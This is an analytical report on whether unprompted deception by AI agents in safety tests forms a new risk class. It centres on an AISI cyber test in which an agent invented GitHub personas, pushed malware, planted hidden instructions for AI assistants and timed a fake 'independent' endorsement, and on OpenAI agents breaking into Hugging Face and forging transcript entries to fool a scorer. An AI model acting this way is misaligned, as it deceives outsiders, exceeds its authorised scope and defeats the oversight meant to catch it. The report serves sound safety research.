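# Deception and impersonation by AI agents during testing: is it a new class of risk, and how should it be classified?

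## Agents, safety tests and the existing categories of AI risk

An AI agent deceives during testing when it causes false beliefs in others because those beliefs help it reach its goal. Impersonation is deception about identity, either about who is writing or about whether the writer is a person at all. In July 2026, an agent being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that examines the most advanced models, invented online identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Whether this is a new class of risk depends on what the existing classes are and what "new" means.

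### Agents and the tests they face

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through many steps towards a goal with little human input. The model itself only produces output such as text. The software around it, which developers call scaffolding, turns some of that output into actions (opening a web page, running a program, saving a note) and feeds the results back so that the model can choose the next step. An agent that can use a browser can usually register an account and post under it.

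*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's access from its permissions. Access is the set of channels through which the agent can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions that people have authorised, such as opening accounts online. An evaluator might connect an agent to the internet so that it can download software, but not authorise it to write to strangers. The scope of a task is the set of targets and actions that its setters have authorised. Any action outside that scope is unsanctioned, whether or not a written rule forbade it.

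Evaluators often test hacking ability in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. In the tests that AISI's *Incident Report* describes, the agent works alone over many steps on a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It attacks the range from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. AISI built its sandboxes from virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones, to keep the agents away from the rest of its infrastructure. AISI deliberately left internet access open, so an agent could contact a stranger without breaking out of the sandbox.

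Companies normally release their strongest models with classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. AISI can switch these off as a trusted testing partner, and did so for this test. A test with the filters on largely measures the filters, because if one stops the model before it attempts an attack, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the attack would have worked. Bengio and colleagues report that, despite filters, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and that safeguards are easier to remove when a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model therefore tests it without filters. Similarly, AISI said it allowed open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it too.

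The fear of underestimating a model gives evaluators another reason to lean towards permissive conditions. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

The drawback is that filters and network limits would also restrain an agent that started acting on outsiders. A capability test measures what a model can do, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do. AISI had prepared only for a capability test, but the results also showed the model's propensity, at least under those conditions.

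### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report* probably has the most widely backed classification of AI harms. More than 100 experts helped produce it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The second edition came out in February 2026, before the July test, and covers evidence published before December 2025. The report divides risks by how the harm comes about.

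Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, such as scams with cloned voices, propaganda, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunction covers systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and include job losses and people's growing dependence on AI for their decisions. (The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Bengio and colleagues say that the three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

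Malfunction has two parts. The first is reliability, the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends. The failures listed under it include made-up facts, basic reasoning errors, trouble with unfamiliar inputs, mishandled tools and conflicts between agents that are supposed to cooperate. Most of these are what people ordinarily call task failure, a wrong or harmful result caused by error or lack of ability.

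The second part is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for severe scenarios, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, although it ordinarily covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For such a scenario to occur, a system would need abilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that offers the opportunity. The researchers concluded that the models of 2025 lacked the abilities. This part treats misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, as a route to losing control, and deception as one of the relevant abilities.

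In the AISI case, an agent deceived a stranger, and its operators shut it down within an hour of noticing. The agent's behaviour counts as a malfunction at the top level because it was unexpected and potentially harmful. The subcategories fit less well. The behaviour was not loss of control in the severe sense, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly separate present-day unintended behaviour from those scenarios and refer the reader to the reliability section. But that section mostly lists mistakes, and a persona built as a means of getting some code approved is hard to describe as a mistake.

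### Three ways to end up with a person who does not exist

The difficulty is clearer when we compare cases with the same outward result. In each of the following cases, someone relies on a person who was not actually involved.

The first is a campaign that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, exposed in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Bogus Bylines", and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives the details. Operators who appeared to be in Iran used seven fake journalist identities to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, prepare the pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They also used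 it to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone seems to have noticed. The articles did better, and one of the outlets that ran them had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

People did the deceiving here. They chose the subject and the targets, and they wanted editors to believe the seven journalists were real. OpenAI's decision to ban the accounts is consistent with this. It also said that this campaign and a Russian one exposed alongside it "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". That comparison may slightly understate the model's role. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI gave the Iranian operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have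 struggled to produce a few years earlier. Either way, AI changed how well the misuse worked but not who was behind it. The usual vocabulary also implies a human author. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as those that conceal the true identity or intentions of "the actors behind them".

In the second case, an agent states a falsehood by mistake. Language models have cited court precedents that do not exist, and reduced fares for bereaved passengers that were not in any airline's policy. An agent compiling a news digest might similarly credit a quotation to a reporter who does not exist. An editor who printed it would be no better off than the editors who printed the Iranian articles, but nobody wanted the false name. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such errors, usually called hallucinations,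 from deception. A hallucination reflects a lack of ability, and the system gains nothing from the reader's response, whereas deception works through that response. The remedies therefore differ. Better training data, or a database against which the system can check its statements, will reduce errors like the invented reporter.

In the third case, the user does not ask for a persona, but the agent invents one to help with the task, as happened in AISI's test. Banning the user would therefore achieve nothing. Making the model more accurate would not obviously help either, and a more capable model might write a more convincing persona.

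A maintainer or an editor sees a name and some text, and can't tell from them which of the three causes applies. Classifying a case by cause requires the agent's instructions, the logs and the transcript of what it did, which usually only the operator or the developer has.

Even with the records, some cases fall in between. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which models were told to reach their goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. It is debatable how much of this behaviour should be attributed to the person who wrote the instruction, since it did not ask for lies. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or database that the agent will read, and so turns the agent against its own user. A fake persona produced this way would look spontaneous to the user but would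 be straightforward misuse by the outsider. An investigator has to rule that out before concluding that the agent came up with the persona by itself.

### Four kinds of misrepresentation

"False identity" is itself a loose term. It covers at least four things that an account can misrepresent:

- That an AI is behind it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a game-playing AI that excused its silence to another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend.
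- That a particular person exists. The seven Iranian bylines are of this kind.
- That it is, or speaks for, some real person. Fraudsters clone the voices of executives to get payments authorised. A milder version turned up on the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that OpenAI had found Russian ChatGPT accounts promoting. Fortune (2026) reached one scholar on its list of authors who had no idea that the site was using her name. Others on the site had died before the institute existed.
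- That it is an independent voice, when it is really speaking in support of itself. The identities in the AISI test did this when they urged the maintainer to approve the agent's own code.

One account can do several of these at once, and an agent that signs up under a plausible human name has already done the first two. They are still worth separating because they harm different people and different checks catch them. Labeling an account as an AI's deals with the first but does little about the fourth. An agent could open three accounts, label each as an AI's, and have them praise its work as if they were unconnected. This would undermine any process that counts opinions, including code review.

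The fourth kind does not need invented people either. The Russian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 ran a supposed research centre in Latin America that was falsely presented as independent. Its local staff were real and, as far as OpenAI could tell, did their research in good faith. Conversely, an invented name may do no harm. Many programmers contribute to public software under pseudonyms, and nobody minds because reviewers judge the code.

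Unlike the other three, posing as a real person has an obvious victim besides the person who is fooled. The person impersonated can complain and may have a legal claim, but no such person exists when an agent invents a journalist.

### What "new" could mean

People who call unprompted deception by agents a new class of risk can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

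People who call the behaviour new may mean that nobody has seen it before. Whether the record supports this depends heavily on how narrowly one describes the event. AI systems have made false statements about themselves for years, as the girlfriend excuse shows. An agent that tries to influence a real maintainer through several invented accounts is much rarer. Almost any incident is unprecedented if described in enough detail, so novelty in this sense is easy to establish and doesn't help much in deciding whether the risk belongs to a new class.

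They may mean that the cause is different. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks by mechanism, so this is the sense that would justify a separate heading in a scheme like that. Supporting this claim requires showing that the deception came neither from a person's instruction nor from a lack of ability, and that it isn't an instance of something researchers already recognise. The main candidate is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

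Or they may mean that the behaviour calls for different safeguards and makes different people answerable. A different cause does not always require a different safeguard. A maintainer who reads unfamiliar code before accepting it is equally protected whether a criminal or an unsupervised agent sent it, and AISI says that standard security practice remains the most effective response for businesses. Testers do seem to need different safeguards, and AISI is adding finer controls on internet access and real-time monitoring of evaluations. Responsibility can also differ. The operators who used the seven fake journalists are the first to answer for them. When an agent invents a persona unasked, there is no such operator, and those who might be responsible are the company that trained the model and the people who gave it a task and unfiltered internet access.

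## What the agents did in the UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range with one it already used. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet in ways that went beyond the test. AISI disclosed this on 4 August in a blog post and a technical report. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the rest came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

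OpenAI (2026) describes the task in more detail than AISI's post does. The agents had to act as security experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final piece of data, the flag. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems they could not. The internet access was meant for downloading tools, but the instructions didn't explain what else the agents could or couldn't do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution.

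### The attack on an open-source project

In the most serious run, an agent running on Mythos 5 first tried ordinary attacks on the test network, which failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent then noticed a machine on the network contacting GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It inferred that the machine downloaded software from GitHub. If so, an attacker could get into the machine by first corrupting that software, a method called a supply-chain attack.

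The agent searched GitHub for words connected with the challenge and chose a public project that seemed to fit. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that keywords and network records matched by coincidence, and that the agent mistook two real developers for legitimate targets. Neither developer had any connection with AISI, so a successful attack would probably not have brought the agent closer to the flag, but it would have put malware into software that other people use.

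The agent registered a GitHub account so it could contribute code, using the anonymity network Tor and a proxy service to get past the sign-up checks. It also researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in. Then it opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, that looked like a routine bug fix. The agent had hidden a program in it that would install malware. It added a comment saying that it had reviewed its own work and thought the change was ready to merge.

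The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from the technical report that follows this run over 34.5 hours. When the pull request alone did not get the code in, the agent tried several other routes:

- It posted a bug report containing hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read it.
- It emailed both maintainers under invented names and sent five file transfers.
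- It left a message that appeared to come from an automated tool, saying that the change had been approved and only needed merging. The intended reader was the next AI agent to look at the page.

Some accounts, including *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security vendor NSFOCUS, describe five emails instead. The two versions may describe the same messages, since file-transfer services usually notify recipients by email. In both versions, some messages carried harmful files, while others only tried to persuade the reader.

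Then another GitHub user warned publicly that the pull request contained malware and should not be merged. The agent denied it, writing that nothing in its change downloaded or executed anything. iTnews reports that the agent also replaced the hidden code with a new variant while publicly claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake.

The agent used a second account to back up its denial. From that account it wrote that it had reviewed the code itself and could see no malware, and from the first account it thanked the second "for the independent verification". The diagram includes a summary of the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts, from just before this. According to the summary, the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own reply, so that it would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The original wording may differ,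 but the plan matches what the agent did, and the delay seems to have had no purpose except to make the two accounts look like different people.

Several news accounts place the fake reviewer before the public warning, but the diagram shows the endorsement coming after it. The agent may have created the account earlier, but on this timeline it used the endorsement to try to get a contribution accepted after someone had already identified it as malicious. AISI also reports that the agent considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

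### Whether any of the personas copied a real person

Accounts differ on whether any of the identities were based on real people. According to a company blog, Hyrax (2026), some were "modeled on real contributors". If that were right, those contributors would have been victims as well as the maintainers.

The wording that comes from AISI points the other way. AISI's post has the agent "creating fake online identities". In the passages of the technical report that Willison quotes, the emails went out under "fabricated personas" and the second account was "masquerading as another human user". A hurried reader could take "another human user" to mean a particular person whom the agent copied, but the more natural meaning is simply a second user. NSFOCUS mentions that the agent signed one message with a Danish name to seem more credible to a Danish-speaking maintainer. That suggests it was making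 up names to suit the reader. (Hyrax has the message signed in Danish, which is a slightly different claim.)

On this evidence the agent invented its personas, and Hyrax's version should carry little weight without a source. The agent also used a false identity when it posed as an automated tool, although it intended that message for another machine.

### Runs that shared accounts

In a separate run, according to iTnews, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents working on the same challenge could find and use them. It later left instructions on how they should coordinate. AISI's post confirms that one agent offered collaboration in public messages and that later agents found and used the accounts and material left behind.

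Despite the sandboxes, the agents could all reach the same public website, which let one run affect another. One agent left notes and credentials in public, and others came across them while searching for a way into the range. "Collaboration" may overstate what happened, since AISI's description does not imply that any two agents conversed.

There is also no sign that this part of the incident was meant to deceive anyone. The messages were public and addressed to other agents. Still, it is harder for an outsider to work out who is behind a contribution when several agents share an account or one agent uses several.

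### The GPT-5.6 Sol run

GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its unsanctioned actions in a single run, in which it used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. That other agent was almost certainly one of the Mythos 5 agents, since the remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions.

OpenAI says the agent used the token to check whether a system inside the range was fetching updates from GitHub or a similar service. It also tried to recover an account and to get around limits on how many requests it could make. Then it registered with outside companies that direct internet traffic or make a private machine reachable from the public internet. iTnews reports that the agent registered with six of these companies and passed four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

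The agent used these services to expose a server it had loaded with attack code for a known flaw in software on the test range. The attack failed because the agent had set up the server in such a way that no normal system would contact it. OpenAI says that there is no evidence that any real system queried the server, and that the server disappeared when the evaluation ended. AISI counted the activity as unsanctioned because it involved real outside accounts and services and the task did not require it.

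No published account describes GPT-5.6 Sol deceiving a person. Passing a CAPTCHA misrepresents a machine as a human, but only to an automated check, which cannot hold false beliefs. Someone who defines deception by its effect on people would therefore leave this run out, but a reader more concerned with whether safeguards against false accounts still work would include it, since the six providers ended up with a customer they had tried to exclude.

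Mythos 5 did similar things. In four of its runs it also made attack tools on its own machine reachable from the public internet, which iTnews describes as the same technique. The two models therefore differ mainly in what Mythos 5 did to people, almost all of which happened in one run.

### How AISI found and stopped the activity

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

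That hour is counted from the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, so part of it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI acknowledges that it caught the traffic through general monitoring and had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agent's use of Tor exposed it, and it needed Tor only because of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that had signed up without Tor might have continued for longer. The other GitHub user's warning appeared before AISI shut the run down, since the agent still had time to answer it.

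Over the following days AISI went through all 122 runs using automated scanning and manual review by experts. It informed OpenAI on 3 August. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users they had interacted with. AISI then began looking for similar behaviour in older tests. By the time of iTnews' August report, it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts containing close to four million messages.

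AISI announced in August that it would work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for this review. Anthropic has also analysed the transcripts. The detailed accounts described here all come from AISI, which ran the test, or from a company whose model took part in it.

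### What harm there was

AISI reported in its post that its investigation had found no resulting real-world harm. In October, AISI (2026) stated more firmly that the incident had caused none. The malicious code never entered the project.

But the agent did get some of its code to run on a stranger's system. A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for examining such code, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI says that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances, and this may be one of them. On an ordinary computer, the same code could have given the agent access to somebody's files.

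AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. "No harm" also leaves out smaller burdens on people who had not agreed to take part in a test. The maintainers had to deal with a hostile contribution and misleading emails, and at least one other person spent time working out what the code did.

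### What the counts can support

AISI's figures give the following rates per run. The row for the five other models, which AISI did not name, follows by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

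The number of actions is the least useful of these figures. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so Mythos 5's total of 17 doesn't show that it misbehaved on 17 separate occasions. The count also depends on where one action ends and the next begins. OpenAI lists two actions for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the first includes reusing the token, trying to recover an account and registering with several companies, which someone else could easily have counted as three or more actions.

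Runs are a better unit, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same nine in 43 for Mythos 5. But there were few runs. If each were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 11% to 35% for nine in 43, and about 0.5% to 15% for one in 35. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are less prone to this behaviour. They had fewer than nine runs each on average, and a model exactly as prone to it as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an incident about one time in eight.

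The runs were not independent either. Agents found accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left, so one run that went out of scope could make the next more likely to do so. In its only affected run, GPT-5.6 Sol used another agent's token. Without the token, the model might have had no affected runs, though it might equally have found another way to the same services. The runs also differed in their instructions, only some of which contained the mistake about the intended solution.

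Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs, but that count includes actions such as exposing its tools to the internet, so it is not the rate at which the model deceived people. AISI describes the pressure on the maintainer and the emails under invented names as parts of a single effort by one agent, which puts deception at one run in 43, or one in 122 across all the models. A single case shows that such deception is possible but gives almost no indication of how often to expect it.

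Järviniemi and colleagues later tried to get more reliable numbers from 100 simulated scenarios in which the model had already failed at a hacking challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The two models ranked in the same order in July, which gives some support for a real difference between them. The rates are much higher than in July, partly because the researchers designed the scenarios to reproduce the conditions of the worst run.

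AISI says that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, that its design choices enabled them to some degree, and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In August it was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Its claim to novelty is narrow. In a statement quoted in Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, AISI says this is the first time it has itself seen deception "of this severity" aimed at a real person, unprompted and in the real world.

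Another caveat is that the models are not commercially available in the configurations AISI tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, but iTnews reports that the invited organisations also receive it without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, Anthropic's generally available model.

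## The case that unprompted deception by agents is a new class of risk

In August 2026, AISI summed up the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". It made two separate claims about what was new, which are easy to confuse.

AISI says that the agent's deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, and that goal-directed deception of this kind had until recently been "largely theoretical". Nobody had told the agent to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating a person instead of a machine to get past a security check. AISI says it was not previously clear that models needed such an instruction after alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend. Part of the surprise was therefore that the testers had assumed this training would prevent social engineering, and it did not.

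The other claim is about where harm comes from. AISI sees a "shift in the risk landscape", in which people who misuse public models are no longer the only source of harm. Capable agents may also cause harm by exceeding their authorised scope inside a laboratory, or wherever else someone has privileged access to them. An agent that broke into a stranger's server during a test, without writing to anybody, would illustrate this shift equally well. The shift is therefore a reason to have a category for unsanctioned actions by agents in general, but a separate category for deception needs further argument.

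### Why the existing remedies fit badly

People who want that separate category can argue for it by checking which existing remedies would have worked in July.

Remedies for misuse that target the user would not have helped here, because AISI was a legitimate tester. Filters on the model's output would help somewhat, since malicious code looks much the same whether or not a user asked for it. They would help less against the personas, because a reviewer's comment calling code harmless contains nothing dangerous in itself. The comment does damage only because the agent posing as the reviewer also wrote the code.

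The usual remedy for task failure is a more capable system. Such a system might have chosen the correct target, but it would then have run the same campaign against different maintainers. It might also have solved the challenge as intended and had no reason to deceive anyone. AISI's findings count against relying on this, because in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

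The agent was also trying to exploit a person's trust. Engineers can't patch a maintainer's willingness to believe a second reviewer the way they can patch a software flaw for every user at once, and volunteer projects would be hard to run without that willingness. Luck helped protect the project in July. The GitHub user who warned the maintainer was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

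The agent's reaction to that warning is another reason for a separate category. People normally correct a faulty system by pointing out the fault. A made-up court case doesn't change when someone questions it, and anyone who looks it up will find that it doesn't exist. In July, by contrast, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and, as SC Media reports, tried to discredit Demir from its second account. A maintainer without time to read the code would have seen two accounts contradicting Demir.

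Concealment is probably the main difference between this behaviour and ordinary malfunction, but human fraud involves concealment too. Each element of the July campaign has precedents, but the combination is hard to place in the existing categories because it resembles misuse, yet no person misused the system. Whether it deserves its own class depends largely on whether it calls for a safeguard that nobody would otherwise have built. AISI now says that evaluators should assume a capable model may act beyond its remit, and should limit in advance how far it can get. This is a change in practice, but it would be just as sensible if agents only hacked machines and never deceived people.

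### Several developers with a similar problem

Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Similar behaviour has appeared at several companies, which makes a quirk of one company's training a less likely explanation. "The labs have multibillion-dollar incentives to not make the models like this," Hobbhahn says, and since they still haven't managed it, he thinks the problem is probably hard to fix. He adds that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

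The commercial incentive may be weaker than this suggests. In an earlier interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hobbhahn said that AI systems are so valuable that companies would test how much misalignment they could get away with. Such a company wants to reduce misbehaviour only to a level its customers will accept, so the behaviour may persist partly because companies tolerate some of it. But Hobbhahn expected them to tolerate it because the problem is hard to solve, so his two remarks are compatible.

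The same interview is evidence that unprompted deception began before July 2026. Hobbhahn described giving a model 100 items to work through; it tried a few, then pretended to have solved the problem. He said that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both released in 2025, lied "quite blatantly". Presumably nobody asked them to. The July agent went further by using invented people to deceive an outsider over many hours. Hobbhahn's argument is more about how hard the behaviour is to remove than about when it began.

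Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects in the same article that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected earlier tests to the internet, and AISI had allowed access on purpose. Hobbhahn could accept this, since his point is about what the agents did once they were online. But their actions also differed, which matters more. Meta's model exploited a vulnerability at another company, which need not involve deceiving anyone, and in AISI's test GPT-5.6 Sol misled only automated checks. There is fairly good evidence that agents from several developers exceed their scope. The evidence that they deceive people is thinner, and much of the evidence from a second developer comes from an attack by OpenAI's agents in the same month.

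### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, took part in the investigation.

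OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking challenges. In each challenge, the agent must retrieve a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. The main message board began with one agent's request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had already been leaving each other messages during training since 12 May, and that they set up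 a new board in July after engineers cleared the old one.

The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Others found agents that were running out of budget and recruited them, sometimes pressing them hard, for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted response. The agents treated this impersonation as a fault to fix, and at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys so that readers could check who had written a message.

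Before the attack, the agents worked mostly on cheating. They had quickly worked out how to generate the correct flag for any challenge. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the specified flaw. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an automated analysis classed 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, the effort was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked whether agents had used the specified flaw, and they could have submitted the flags they already had.

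### Whom the agents deceived

The agents' most elaborate deception targeted this imagined scorer. They developed ways to make a transcript show one command when a different one had run. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests. In every case METR saw, the agents' reasoning about manipulating transcripts was about fooling the scorer, not people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, points out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the same techniques would also affect transcripts a human might review.

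There are fewer examples of agents misleading people, and these examples are milder than what happened in AISI's test. One agent submitted a malicious draft pull request to a private Hugging Face code repository, described the change as temporary network diagnostics, and asked that nobody merge it. METR calls this "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". The agent in AISI's test needed a maintainer's approval and kept pressing for it, whereas a draft marked as not for merging needs no approval. The false description would mainly have discouraged anyone who noticed the draft from looking closer.

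Another agent chose among stolen user accounts to request access to a restricted dataset. It picked one that looked more established and was therefore more likely to win approval. If a person handled the request, the agent was exploiting a real user's reputation. This is different from inventing a reviewer, and arguably worse, because the user could be blamed for what followed.

A third agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but noted that this might count as social engineering and asked on the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as "social engineering outside the sandbox", and the third agent dropped it. Judging by its handle, the agent that objected to emailing one of the company's users had earlier helped to break into the company by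 finding the Hugging Face credentials.

Many of the agents in this exchange had impossible tasks and had already done a lot of hacking, yet they stopped short of contacting a person. So not every agent turns to deceiving people when the legitimate routes run out. But if an agent can treat hacking a company and manipulating a person so differently, evaluators may learn little about one from a test for the other, which is a reason to track them separately. This was one exchange among tens of thousands of messages, however, and other agents might have answered differently.

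More generally, METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about avoiding detection by humans. Many recognised that the attack was out of scope, but METR's scan found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Keeping quiet is a failure of a kind, but it is quite different from writing a false endorsement and timing it to look independent.

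OpenAI blames four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It does not treat deception as a separate cause. OpenAI also tested its ordinary safeguards and found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these evaluations more than a hundredfold. METR thinks the misuse filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. Protections designed for ordinary users can therefore restrain an agent that no malicious user is directing, at least when it is hacking. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for deceiving people.

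### Limits on the investigation

METR's findings are the best outside evidence on the attack, but the investigators had limited time and a narrow scope. Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed to seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the period from 14 to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

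The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They were not asked to determine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. These questions matter most for deciding whether the cause is new. METR had itself called for broader inquiries the month before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers run the models involved, search the training data and ideally test the effect of removing parts of it. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

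OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. METR also says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that it stands by its conclusions.

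Another limitation most affects the finding that agents rarely tried to evade humans. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The analyst that wrote up the disguised pull request failed to make clear that the request was deceptive. METR warns that its scans may have missed stronger examples, especially if they occurred only a few times. A campaign like the one in AISI's test, which was confined to a single run, is the kind of rare event the scans could have missed.

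### How far the claim of novelty reaches

AISI's "first time" claim has a similar limit. When AISI made the statement that Liu and Gold quote, it was still auditing past evaluations for comparable behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. The July run may well be the first publicly known case to meet every condition in that statement, including the severity and the real-world setting, but each condition narrows the category.

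AISI's post is also inconsistent in its wording, referring to "potentially deceptive behaviours" in one passage and simply to deception in others. The more cautious wording fits AISI's doubts about whether the model knew its targets were real. If the model thought the maintainers were part of the exercise, the incident looks more like a failure to distinguish the exercise from the real world than a new willingness to deceive people.

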